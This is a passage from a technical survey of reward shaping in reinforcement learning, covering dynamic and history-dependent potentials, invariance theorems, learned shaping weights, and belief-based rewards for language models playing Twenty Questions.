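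People who train agents by giving feedback also seem to change their standard as the agent learns, without meaning to. Bahrpeyma describes a 2017 study by MacGlashan and colleagues, which found that trainers judge an action against what the agent can currently do, so an action they praise early on may earn no praise later. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treated the feedback as a measure of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, rather than as an ordinary reward.

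### What counts as dynamic shaping

Under almost any shaping function, the shaping reward varies from step to step, so variation alone doesn't make shaping dynamic. Bahrpeyma calls shaping dynamic only if someone or something revises the shaping function itself, using information that arrives after training has begun. If θ stands for the numbers that define the function, such as its weights, then each revision has the form

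new θ = U(old θ, new information)

where U is the rule for updating them. The information can come from the agent's experience, a human trainer or another model. The task reward must also stay in place, so replacing it with a series of new rewards would not count.

In the grid with four flags, for example, the agent's potential rises each time it collects a flag. This is still fixed shaping, because the designer set the potential for each number of flags before training started. If a program re-estimated those potentials from the agent's attempts, the shaping would be dynamic.

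The line between fixed and dynamic shaping isn't always clear. Bahrpeyma classes a bonus that fades on a timetable as dynamic, even if the designer wrote the whole timetable in advance, because the amount of training so far counts as information. A percentile schedule is also hard to place because its formula stays the same while the standard in centimetres keeps changing. The schedule is dynamic if the standard is considered part of the rule, but fixed if the last nine responses are considered an input to the rule. Bahrpeyma treats the changing visit counts in novelty bonuses as part of the rule, and so classes those bonuses as dynamic.

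### Revising a potential safely

The original policy-invariance theorem assumes that the potential never changes. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. If Φ(s, t) is the score of state s at time t, the shaping term for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

The proof uses the same cancellation as before. Along any path, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

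[γΦ(s₁, 1) − Φ(s₀, 0)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, 2) − Φ(s₁, 1)] + …

Both copies of γΦ(s₁, 1) use the potential as it stood at time 1, when the agent was in s₁, so they cancel even if the potential has changed since time 0. After T steps, this leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0)

The first term disappears under the same conditions as for a fixed potential. The second term is set before the agent acts, so every policy gets the same total shaping reward.

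The times in the formula are easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent starts at position 2 of the five-position corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9. The designer believes the goal is at position 4 and uses minus the distance to it as the potential. After the agent's first step, the designer learns that the goal is at position 0 and switches to minus the distance to 0. The theorem requires the first step to use the old potential for the state the agent left and the new potential for the state it entered. A programmer might instead use the old potential for both states in the first step and the new one for every later step.

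| Route to the goal at position 0 | Task reward | Shaping reward, correct times | Shaping reward, old potential for the whole first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there: 2, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Wrong way first: 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 3.80 |

When the times are correct, both routes earn 2.0 in shaping reward, and the direct route remains better. The mistake makes it better for the agent to go the wrong way first, because it collects a reward for approaching the old goal and then more rewards for coming back.

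Under the theorem, a designer can correct a bad potential during training without changing which policy is best. A changing potential can also include information that arrives after learning starts, which the agent's starting estimates can't.

Like the original theorem, this one doesn't guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma also warns against relying on it too heavily when the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates. The shaping reward for a step then depends on both the agent's state and what it has learned so far. In Bahrpeyma's view, any guarantee applies to a larger problem that includes the learner's memory, so invariance in the original task doesn't automatically follow.

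### Fading the help out

The simplest way to change shaping is to lower its weight from 1 to 0 during training. The agent gets the most help at the beginning, when it knows least, and by the end it is learning from the task reward alone. At that point, even a badly designed bonus can't change which policy is best.

The agent may still not find that policy if the shaping is withdrawn before it has learned enough to do without it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one agent's score fell sharply as its novelty bonus faded and never recovered.

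Fading a potential-based term involves the same timing problem as in the corridor. Multiplying the whole term by the current weight gives

w_t[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

which uses the same weight for both states. The form covered by the theorem is

γw_{t+1}Φ(s′) − w_tΦ(s)

If the weight falls evenly over a million steps, it changes by only a millionth at each step, so the difference is tiny. A sudden cut mid-episode matters more. A designer can avoid the problem by changing the weight only between episodes, which keeps the weighted potential fixed within each episode. None of the timetabled methods in Bahrpeyma's review used the safe form.

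A timetable also needs tuning for each task. Fading out the shaping reward over a million steps might suit a robot that learns to grasp in half a million, but it would remove the reward too early for one that needs three million. A rule that ties the reward's weight to the agent's success rate might suit both.

Bahrpeyma describes several methods that respond to the learner in this way. Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the timetable with a "teacher" program that adjusts the weights of the extra rewards as the learner becomes more capable. They reported better results than with manually designed rewards, in simulated navigation and with a physical vehicle driving off-road. In Marom and Rosman's 2018 method, the designer supplies beliefs about the reward, which count for less as the agent collects its own evidence. Under certain conditions, the agent is guaranteed to learn an optimal policy.

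A third method, from 2025, draws shaping rewards at random from a range of plausible success rates. If an agent has succeeded in one of two attempts from a state, its true success rate there could be almost anything, so the reward varies widely, which encourages exploration. After 500 successes in 1,000 attempts, nearly all the plausible rates lie between 0.47 and 0.53, so the reward becomes steady. Exploration therefore declines without anyone having to decide when it should end.

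### Learning how much to trust the advice

A single weight treats all of the designer's advice as equally good. In 2020, Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, gave each state and action its own weight and had a program learn the weights during training. The agent's reward is

task reward + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

where f is the designer's shaping function and z is the learned weight. Training alternates between two steps:

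1. The agent improves its policy using the shaped reward with the current weights.
2. The program adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more task reward.

The second step is difficult because the weights affect the task reward only indirectly, through what the agent learns. The program has to estimate how the policy would have changed if a weight had been slightly different. One of the team's three methods does this by working back through the agent's latest update. For example, if a larger bonus for pushing a cart to the right would have made the agent push right more often, and pushing right led to more task reward than usual, the program raises the weight on that bonus. A second method also takes earlier updates into account, which takes more computation. The third makes the weights an input to the policy, so the program can calculate directly how the policy responds to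 them.

Hu and colleagues first tested the methods on pole-balancing. The agent lost 1 point if the pole fell and otherwise got no task reward. The shaping function added 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning, which helps to balance it. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, and the results were averaged over 20 runs. In the version with a limited set of pushes, agents without shaping levelled off at about 170 steps, while agents with shaping came close to 200. In the version where the agent could choose any force, shaping made little difference to performance, but the learned weights on the shaping reward rose from 1 to as much as 1.8, so the methods had identified it as useful.

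However, agents that received the same bonus with a fixed weight of 1 also did better than agents trained without it. The experiment therefore shows that learning the weights does little harm when the advice is good, but it isn't strong evidence that changing the shaping during training is better than keeping it fixed.

The case for learned weights depends more on what happens when the shaping reward is bad. Hu and colleagues also ran tests on five simulated robots, and separate tests with a harmful shaping function. They report that their methods could ignore unhelpful rewards and sometimes turn harmful ones into useful ones. A negative weight can do this. For example, if the designer mistakenly rewards the agent for pushing the cart away from the lean, a weight of −1 turns that bonus into a penalty. In principle, this could also correct the errors of the two students who rewarded a robot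 arm for moving away from the cabinet.

The learned weights are specific to one task, but the procedure accepts any shaping function for any task with a measurable reward. The designer's judgement matters less because the program can correct some mistakes, but someone still has to supply the shaping function.

The same principle can apply to training a language model to reason. Developers may want shorter answers, but a fixed penalty for length could stop the model from working through hard problems before it has learned to solve them. They could instead multiply the penalty by the model's current success rate on each problem, so that the pressure to be brief increases as the model improves. Suppose the full penalty is 0.1 points per thousand tokens. A 4,000-token answer would lose 0.3 points on a problem the model solves in 12 of 16 attempts, but only 0.025 on one it solves once in 16. If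 short answers are valuable in themselves, though, the penalty is partly a task reward and not just a shaping term.

### What the program needs before it can adapt

A program that adjusts shaping to increase the task reward has nothing to go on if the agent never receives any. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (2022), therefore combined a learned shaping reward with a novelty bonus:

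task reward + learned reward + λ/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to similar states plus a constant that limits the first bonus. The novelty bonus can lead the agent to its first successes, which the program then uses to improve the learned reward. Devidze and colleagues proved that combining the bonus with the learned reward helps in a simple chain of states with a distant reward and distracting areas. They also found the combination effective in several other environments with sparse or noisy rewards.

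Like CenRA, the older ReLara system uses a second learning agent to choose the extra rewards. Ma, Sima and colleagues presented it in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (2024). The reward agent starts untrained, so its first rewards are random. Ma and colleagues argue that this randomness widens exploration by pushing the policy in different directions. The rewards become more informative as the reward agent learns. ReLara performed well on robot-control tasks with sparse rewards, but the team has no proof that the two agents will converge when trained together.

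This lack of guarantees is common. Bahrpeyma compared 21 dynamic shaping methods and found none that both chose its shaping by measured performance and guaranteed that the best policies would stay exactly the same. The theory does not rule out such a method. For example, a program could adjust a potential instead of a reward and use the form that Devlin and Kudenko proved safe.

### When the reward moves faster than the agent learns

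Changing a shaping function can also make an agent temporarily worse. Suppose an agent has learned that two actions in a state are worth 0.9 and 0.81. If a program then raises the potential of that state by 0.5, leaving the state earns 0.5 less. The correct values become 0.4 and 0.31, so the better action is still better by the same amount.

But the agent updates only the action it tries. It takes the first action, gets less than expected, and lowers its estimate. Once that estimate falls below 0.81, the agent switches to the second action, which is worse. It then has to lower its estimate of that action too before it ranks the two correctly again. The revision of the potential was safe, but it temporarily undid something the agent had already learned.

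If the potential keeps changing before the agent can adapt, learning may never converge. The risk is greater when the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, because errors in those estimates can affect the reward used to correct them.

One remedy is to change the shaping more slowly than the policy. Devidze and colleagues therefore update the policy more often than the learned reward. Bahrpeyma suggests limiting how often the potential changes, or calculating it from a slower-changing copy of the value network, but presents these as precautions rather than proven solutions. There is no general rule for how quickly the shaping can change before learning becomes unstable. A designer may therefore have to tune the speed of adaptation for each task, which brings back some of the manual work that adaptation was supposed to remove.

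### Old rewards in stored experience

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms save the agent's experience in a memory called a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. If the shaping changes, the buffer contains rewards from earlier versions.

In the corridor where the designer was wrong about the goal, a step from position 3 to position 4 originally earned a shaping reward of 1, but it earns −0.6 under the corrected potential. An agent that learns from the original record will still get some encouragement to walk away from the goal.

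The program can keep the original scores, which preserves an accurate record but leaves the agent learning from a mixture of old and new rewards. It can also recalculate the whole shaping term with the current potential. The agent then learns from ordinary potential-based shaping, but only until the next revision changes its rewards again. Recalculating only the score of the state the agent entered is a mistake, because the terms would no longer cancel. In this example, it would give a reward of −2.6, which neither potential would have produced.

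The program could also empty the buffer after each revision, but this throws away useful experience. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience avoid the storage problem but must still adjust to a changing reward. Ma and colleagues recalculate the extra rewards with the latest reward agent whenever they reuse old experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best.

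### A guarantee that turned out to be wrong

It can be hard to tell whether a changing shaping term preserves the best policy. Advice is often about actions, such as "push the cart towards the side the pole is leaning", which makes it awkward to express as a score for states. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential automatically.

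If A(s, a) is the reward the adviser would like to give, the program learns a separate value function, Φ, from the negative of that reward. Once learning has settled, on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

The shaping term is a difference in potentials whose average value is exactly the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would stay the same because the potentials cancel, leaving only the negative of the initial potential, which they could set to zero.

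One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid and advice worth 1 point for every move right or down, towards the goal in the far corner. Agents that received these points directly got worse over time as they discovered loops. Those given the converted advice learned faster than agents without advice. The method also beat four alternatives at pole-balancing.

But Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in papers from 2020 and 2022 that Bahrpeyma summarises, that the method can change the best policy. Counting from the start of training, the term left over after the cancellation is minus the initial potential, which is zero. But the agent also chooses actions later, and counting from time t, the leftover term is −Φ(s, a, t), which is no longer zero. If the potential depended only on the state, this term would be the same for every action, but here it also depends on the action, so it can change which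 action looks best.

A shaping term that faithfully reproduces any advice will also reproduce bad advice. In the earlier corridor example, a bonus of 0.3 for every step towards the goal made it better to walk back and forth forever. If the method converts that bonus perfectly, the agent still gets 0.3 on average for each step towards the goal, so it has the same reason to keep walking back and forth.

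Adding the current potential back when the agent compares actions restores the guarantee, but Behboudian and colleagues found that this removed much of the method's benefit. They proposed PIES instead, the fading method that Forbes and colleagues later tried on a novelty bonus. In its original form, PIES leaves the reward unchanged and fades out the advice's direct influence on the choice of actions.

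The error could easily go unnoticed in the original experiments. Pole-balancing agents are supposed to keep going for as long as possible, so an endless cycle of rewards can help them, as Harutyunyan and colleagues themselves pointed out. Bahrpeyma recommends testing dynamic methods with deliberately misleading advice, which is more likely to reveal whether the agent can still find the best policy.

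## Shaping that depends on the agent's whole history

The methods in the previous section revise the shaping rule while the agent learns. A designer can get a similar effect with a rule that never changes, if the rule takes the agent's history as its input. For example, "reward the agent for beating its own record" is a fixed rule, but the reward for a step depends on everything the agent did before.

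Bahrpeyma would call such a rule static. Its practical advantage is that one fixed rule could serve many tasks while the rewards it produces adapt to each.

### What the current state leaves out

Suppose an agent is searching four rooms for a single hidden goal and has reached the door of the third. Whether it should get a bonus for going in depends on its history as well as its position. If it hasn't found the goal or been inside this room, the goal may be there. If it has searched the room and found nothing, a bonus would waste its time. If it has already found the goal in the second room, the third isn't worth a visit, even if it is unexplored.

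A shaping function that depends only on the current state has to give the same reward in all three cases. A visit count can distinguish a searched room from an unsearched one, but it doesn't record what the agent found, so it would keep rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal.

*CIG* (2026) points out that an exploration bonus needs both the agent's lifetime record, which shows what is still uncertain, and the record of the current episode, which shows what the agent has just checked. A bonus based only on the current episode would reward the agent for entering a room it had searched a hundred episodes earlier. If the bonus instead used only a lifetime record that is updated between episodes, it could reward the same discovery several times in one episode.

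### A reward function with a memory

Singh and colleagues tackled the optimal reward problem by trying thousands of candidate reward functions one by one, an approach that works only for simple functions. Zheng and colleagues worked on the same problem by having a program learn a history-dependent reward function from many simulated lifetimes.

The reward function in this work is a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step. It takes in the latest state, action and task reward, and whether the episode has ended, and outputs a single number as the reward for that step. The memory carries over from one episode to the next, so the reward can depend on the agent's whole lifetime.

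The agent observes only the current state and learns only from the network's rewards. In Bahrpeyma's terms this is reward replacement, although the difference between the learned reward and the task reward acts as a shaping term.

If η stands for the network's weights, the program tries to maximise

J(η) = E[G_life], where G_life = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, … are the task rewards over the agent's whole lifetime. E averages over tasks drawn from the task distribution, random initial policies, and chance events.

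To improve η, the program works back through the agent's updates, much as Hu and colleagues' program did to learn the weights on its shaping rewards. If θ stands for the agent's policy weights, the calculation multiplies three factors:

∇_η J = E[G_life × ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) × ∇_η θ]

The first factor is the task reward the agent went on to earn. The second measures how a change in the policy weights would have changed the probability of the action the agent took. The third measures how a slightly different reward would have changed those weights.

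This is called a meta-gradient. Calculating it exactly would require tracing the effect of η through thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues traced the effect through only five, and trained another recurrent network to estimate how much task reward the agent would collect in the rest of its lifetime.

### Rewards for four small worlds

The team trained a reward function for each of four grid worlds and tested it in 30 runs on new agents with random initial policies.

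Empty Rooms has four rooms and an invisible goal, which stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes but moves between lifetimes. Agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the task reward or a count-based bonus. The learned reward encouraged an agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. Count-based and prediction-error bonuses also encouraged exploration, but they hindered the agent once it had found the goal.

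The program learned on its own to reward novelty, because the goal could be anywhere. It also learned when to stop rewarding it, because there was only one goal.

Random ABC is a 5-by-5 room with three objects, A, B and C. In each lifetime, A is worth a random amount between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object, and a lifetime has 50 episodes.

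An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A once earns 0.25 less on average, because A's average value is zero. But an agent that tries both and then keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 in each of the remaining 48 episodes, which adds up to about 7 points more than always going to C. The learned reward led agents to nearly this strategy. It encouraged them to visit A and C in the first few episodes and then return to whichever was better, and it discouraged them from visiting B in every episode.

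Key-Box puts A, B and C in boxes that the agent can open only after picking up a key. The key gives no reward, and everything moves to random places in each episode, which gives over 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward didn't learn to open any box, while those trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy. As in Singh and colleagues' experiment with food in boxes, an automatic search found a way to reward a subgoal.

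Non-stationary ABC swaps the values of A and C, which are 1 and −1, every 250 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered from the swaps faster than the others. A few episodes before a swap, the network began to give negative rewards for going to the currently better object. This made the agents' behaviour more random, so they adapted more quickly to the swap. A reward based only on the current state couldn't do this, because the state doesn't show how many episodes have passed.

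### Removing the history

To test whether the history mattered, the team trained a version of the reward network that received only the current time step. It did much worse. They also trained a version that kept the history but maximised task reward within each episode instead of over the lifetime. This version did worse than the original in every world except Empty Rooms. In Random ABC, for example, an episode in which the agent tries A and loses a point counts as a failure under per-episode training, even if what the agent learned helps it in the next 48 episodes.

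The worlds were designed to require this kind of memory, so the test shows that the network used the history but does not establish that most tasks require it.

The agents also had unusually little memory. They could carry information between episodes only through gradual changes in their policy weights, so the reward function served as their memory. A designer could instead build memory into the agent.

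### Transferring a reward or a policy

RL², an existing method, does this by training a recurrent network to choose the actions, with a memory that lasts for the whole lifetime, and transferring this policy to new tasks. When only the task changed, RL² did better than the learned reward. Its agents had already learned to move around the grid, whereas agents with a learned reward started from random behaviour. The learned-reward agents eventually performed about as well as RL², and they outperformed agents that started from a policy trained with MAML.

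The learned reward transferred better than learned policies when the agent's controls changed. In Random ABC, Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down. New agents still learned well from the old reward function, but the transferred RL² and MAML policies did poorly. The reward function also worked for agents with four additional diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained with a different algorithm. The old policies couldn't be used in either case.

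Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what the agent should do, while a policy captures how to do it. The learned reward depends on changes in the agent's state, not on the actions that cause them, so it is the same whichever action moves the agent left.

The Q-learning result partly answers the objection that the best reward depends on the learner, since a reward can help a new learner without being the best one for it. But these transfer tests all took place in one 5-by-5 room, and the new learners had the same main limitation as the old ones: no memory of earlier episodes.

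### The caterpillar's problem

A recurrent network can learn which histories to reward, but that doesn't explain why they deserve a reward. Lidayan and colleagues offer an explanation by treating learning itself as a decision problem.

They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. The agent doesn't know which task it is in, but it starts with a prior probability for each possible task and updates these probabilities as it acts. A state in the BAMDP is a pair (s, h), where s is the agent's ordinary state and h is its history. A policy for the BAMDP specifies what to do after any possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The policy that earns the most reward on average while it learns is called Bayes-optimal.

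Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating brings 21 points per step. Moving to or from a nearby bush loses it 5 points. There is a one in ten chance that eating at the bush brings 150 points per step, and otherwise it brings nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

If the caterpillar stays on the weed for ever, it earns 21 / 0.05 = 420. If it goes to the bush and tries to eat, it can stay if there is food and return to the weed if there isn't. Once it is at the bush, this plan is worth

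0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (0 − 5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

After discounting by one step and subtracting 5 for the trip, the plan is worth 600, so the caterpillar should check the bush.

Many common learning algorithms wouldn't choose to go to the bush, because they compare fixed plans, as if they would never learn anything more. Going to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth only 280, while staying on the weed is worth 420. The trip is worthwhile because the agent can change plans after seeing the bush, an option this comparison leaves out.

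Checking isn't always right, however. With a discount factor of 0.5, the trip would be worth 13.6 and staying on the weed 42. A Bayes-optimal learner would then stay and never find out whether the bush had food. Such a learner can therefore never discover the best policy for the task in some cases.

### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of being in state s with history h into two parts:

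- The value of opportunity is what the state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet, V*(s, h₀).
- The value of information is the difference the history makes, V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀).

Both assume that the agent acts in the best possible way from then on. For the caterpillar on its weed, they work out as follows:

| What the caterpillar knows about the bush | Total value | Value of opportunity | Value of information |
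|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| It has food | 2,845 | 600 | 2,245 |
| It is empty | 420 | 600 | −180 |

Bad news has a negative value under this definition because it removes the possibility of good news, which the 600 included. But if the caterpillar could learn the answer without making the trip, it would still gain 0.1 × 2,245 − 0.9 × 180 = 62.5 points on average.

In these terms, a reward for being near the goal signals the value of opportunity, and a novelty bonus signals the value of information. Each helps if the learner underestimates that value and the signal tracks it reasonably well. Watching a noisy television has no value of information because nothing on it helps the agent earn more reward.

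The split also explains why the prior matters. A bonus for visiting a bush helps the agent if one bush in ten has food, but misleads it if only one in a million does.

### Potentials over histories

Lidayan and colleagues then extend potential-based shaping from states to histories. The potential φ is a score for the agent's whole history, and the shaping term for a step is

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

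For example, φ could be the number of different squares the agent has visited in its lifetime. With γ = 0.99 and 20 squares visited so far, a step to a new square gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 21 − 20 = 0.79, and a step to a familiar one gives 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2.

One of the paper's two theorems covers meta-learning, where a program searches for a good learning algorithm by trying it on many tasks. If the program receives a shaping term of this form, any algorithm that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it. As in the usual proof, the shaping rewards cancel over a lifetime, leaving only −φ(h₀), which is the same for every algorithm because they all start with an empty history. Conversely, for any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some problem in which it makes a worse algorithm look best.

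That guarantee concerns the algorithm's performance over a whole lifetime. An ordinary agent usually tries to maximise its reward within an episode. If an episode starts at time t and lasts N steps, its shaping rewards add up to

γ^N φ(h_{t+N}) − φ(h_t)

The first term depends on what the agent does during the episode, so it can change which policy is best. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, as Grześ recommends for ordinary potentials, would cancel this term. But Lidayan and colleagues consider this inappropriate when the reward is for information, because what the agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

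Their other theorem requires φ to be bounded and never to fall. Under these conditions, for any margin of error, there is a point in training after which the best policy with shaping is within that margin of the best policy for the task. In a maze with 100 squares, the count of visited squares can rise at most 99 times after the start. Once it stops rising, the agent can't gain any more by exploring.

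The guarantee is approximate and takes effect only after some unspecified time. Until then, the agent may earn more shaped reward by exploring than by doing the task. A potential can also meet the theorem's conditions without being useful. If a television has 1,000 channels, the number of different channels the agent has watched is bounded and never falls, but rewarding the agent for increasing it could waste a lot of training time. With unlimited new channels, the potential has no upper bound and the theorem doesn't apply.

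The proof also assumes that every episode has the same length. Suppose the potential has settled at 10. With γ = 0.99, each step then gives a shaping reward of −0.1, so an episode that ends after 20 steps loses less than one that lasts 200. This could encourage the agent to end episodes early. The solution is to add up the shaping rewards for the missing steps and apply them when the episode ends.

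*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar aim. It also starts from a BAMDP and looks for a reward based on the agent's beliefs whose effect disappears as training continues, leaving the original task.

### Choosing between two arms

Lidayan and colleagues tested the meta-learning theorem on a gambling task with two arms. One arm pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent has ten pulls. The agent is a recurrent network, and a meta-learner adjusts it over many such tasks. Without shaping, the agents switch between the arms too much at first, and the meta-learner reduces this only gradually.

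To speed this up, the team set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. This encourages the agent to keep pulling that arm. The meta-learner found good agents sooner and still ended up with the best strategy.

They also tried giving the same number directly as a reward, but the meta-learner then settled on agents that stayed too long with the first arm that paid. If an agent picks arms at random until one pays, that arm is the bad one one time in ten. The agent should leave it after a few failures, but the direct reward makes it worth staying.

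In a test of ordinary learning, one lever out of 100 gave 10 points. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, agents tried more levers than they did without shaping and still learned to pull the right one every time. Agents with a bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the right lever and others, because they continued to earn rewards for variety.

### Why the record works in Mountain Car

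Mountain Car is a slightly more realistic test, with episodes of at most 200 steps. Rewarding the car for its current distance from the bottom of the valley led it to avoid the flag, while rewarding it for setting new distance records helped it learn.

The team also tried the current distance as an ordinary potential. This preserved the best policy but didn't help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the penalties for rolling back down may be the reason. Suppose the car climbs 0.2 units to the right, rolls back to the bottom, and then climbs 0.3 to the left. Ignoring discounting, the shaping rewards are:

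| Movement | Potential = current distance | Potential = greatest distance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 on the right | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Back to the bottom | −0.2 | 0 |
| Up to 0.3 on the left | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The car has to roll back and build up speed to climb higher. A reward based on the current distance penalises rolling back, but one based on the record does not. Because the record carries over between episodes, the car can't earn the same reward again by repeating an old climb.

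The car's record can't be worked out from its position and speed, so no potential based on the current state alone could give these rewards. The record never decreases and is bounded by the valley's width, so it meets the conditions of the theorem for ordinary learning.

The car sometimes set a record by luck before it could climb that far reliably. The team therefore smoothed the potential, so that each step moved it only halfway from its old value to the new record. The direct reward failed partly because of its size. A smaller reward for current distance might not have led the car to avoid the flag, whereas the guarantee for the record-based reward holds at any scale.

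### Converting a curiosity bonus

The condition that the potential never falls excludes many familiar bonuses. Prediction error rises and falls as the agent moves, so it can't be used directly. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. One scores each state by how badly a fixed model predicts its features, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The other is the best accuracy the agent's own model has achieved so far on a fixed set of test transitions, which rewards the agent for learning how the world works.

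The test used a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and the task reward at the far end. Agents with a large enough ordinary curiosity bonus reliably ended up watching the television and earned almost no task reward. Agents with the converted bonus found the task reward sooner than agents without any bonus and kept going back to it.

This is a neat repair, but a person had to design it. The team had to choose the fixed model, the test transitions and the relative weight of the two parts, and they describe the conversion as straightforward but manual. In Mountain Car, they also had to choose what to record.

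### The cost of learning from lifetimes

Zheng and colleagues' method avoids this manual work but needs far more computation. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward function 200,000 times. Their settings for Random ABC, where an agent's lifetime lasts at most 500 steps, imply roughly 250 million steps of training. That much training makes sense only if many agents will use the reward.

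Larger tasks would need much more training. *GREMLIN* (2026) gives figures for DiscoRL, a related method that learns an agent's update rule instead of its reward. Each DiscoRL agent trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps, and the best rule it learned from 57 Atari games took about 34 billion steps in total. A history-dependent reward might need fewer, but the program would still have to observe many long lifetimes.

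The learned reward doesn't need a hand-chosen potential, but it lacks the guarantee that history potentials have. Meta-learning would have the same guarantee if the program learned a potential over histories instead of a reward, but neither team tried this.

### Larger tests with language models

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) tested history-dependent rewards on much larger learners in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. They trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters to play Twenty Questions, in which the model has 20 turns to guess a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions.

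The value of a question depends on what the model already knows. "Is it alive?" may be a good first question, but asking it again is useless. The team therefore measured the probability, b, that the model assigned to the secret word given the conversation so far. A turn earned

λ × max(log b_t − log b_{t−1}, 0)

on top of the reward for winning, along with penalties for repetition, bad formatting and taking too many turns. With λ = 0.1, a question that raises the probability from 1% to 4% earns about 0.14.

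They compared this with StarPO, a method that gives the same credit to every turn in a game. The table shows how often each model guessed words that it hadn't seen in training:

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | StarPO | With the belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model not trained specifically for the game, guessed correctly 14.4% of the time. The models trained with the belief reward also did better than those trained with StarPO on tasks they hadn't practised. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 28.5 percentage points higher at solving murder mysteries and about 11 points higher at customer service. It also kept improving when allowed 50 questions instead of 20.

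This is good evidence that a reward based on history can work beyond small grids, and that the skills it teaches can transfer. But it doesn't isolate the effect of history, because the method also gave each turn its own credit. The history was a single game of at most 20 turns, much shorter than a lifetime of many episodes. The reward also requires knowing the right answer during training, so it wouldn't work for questions nobody has answered.

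The reward also isn't potential-based. If the probability falls from 4% to 1%, the model loses nothing, and it can earn the same reward again when the probability recovers. Auzina and colleagues found that ignoring the falls made training more stable. However, training collapsed when λ, the weight on the belief reward, was 0.5 or more.

Keeping the falls wouldn't have guaranteed invariance either. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a model for changes in the beliefs of the person it is trying to persuade, counting falls as well as rises. Over a conversation, these rewards sum to the final belief minus the initial belief. The final belief depends on what the model does, so the shaping favours conversations that end with a higher belief, whether or not they achieve the task. Lidayan and colleagues had to deal with the same leftover term in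 ordinary episodes.

Rewarding useful changes in belief has become fairly common. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) lists two other systems, CURIO and ECHO, that reward each turn for improving a belief about something hidden. *ECHO* (2026) explains that history matters because the same question can be informative with one set of remaining possibilities and uninformative with another.

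Other systems compare whole attempts. *RetroAgent* (2026) estimates how much progress a language model made in each attempt and rewards only attempts that beat the best earlier result on the same task. Like the record in Mountain Car, that standard never falls. Even a failed attempt can earn a reward if it got further than all earlier ones. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt for its improvement over the previous one, so a model could earn a reward just for recovering from a bad attempt.

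### Putting the memory in the agent

A language model can also read the record of its earlier attempts, so its reward function may not need to keep track of them. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains models on series of attempts at the same task. Each attempt can draw on the earlier ones, and an early attempt gets credit if it helps a later one succeed. This is similar to RL², where the policy has a memory of past attempts, so the reward can stay simple.

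*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) found that this kind of training led a model to explore more after failing. In a maze where it could see only its surroundings, the model visited more new places on its second and third attempts than a model trained on single episodes. It also began to summarise its failures and try something different, although nobody had instructed it to reflect or given it a bonus for exploring.

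These results weaken the case for giving history-dependent rewards to agents that can remember. If an agent can use its own history and learns from the results of many attempts, the task reward may be enough to teach it when to explore. This fits Sorg and colleagues' conjecture that shaping compensates for a learner's limits. The agents in Random ABC had almost no memory, so they needed a reward function that kept track of their history.

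The model still has to earn the task reward sometimes. If every attempt in a series fails, the model gets no information about which one came closest, however well it remembers them. A reward for beating the best previous attempt would help here, provided the measure of progress is sound.
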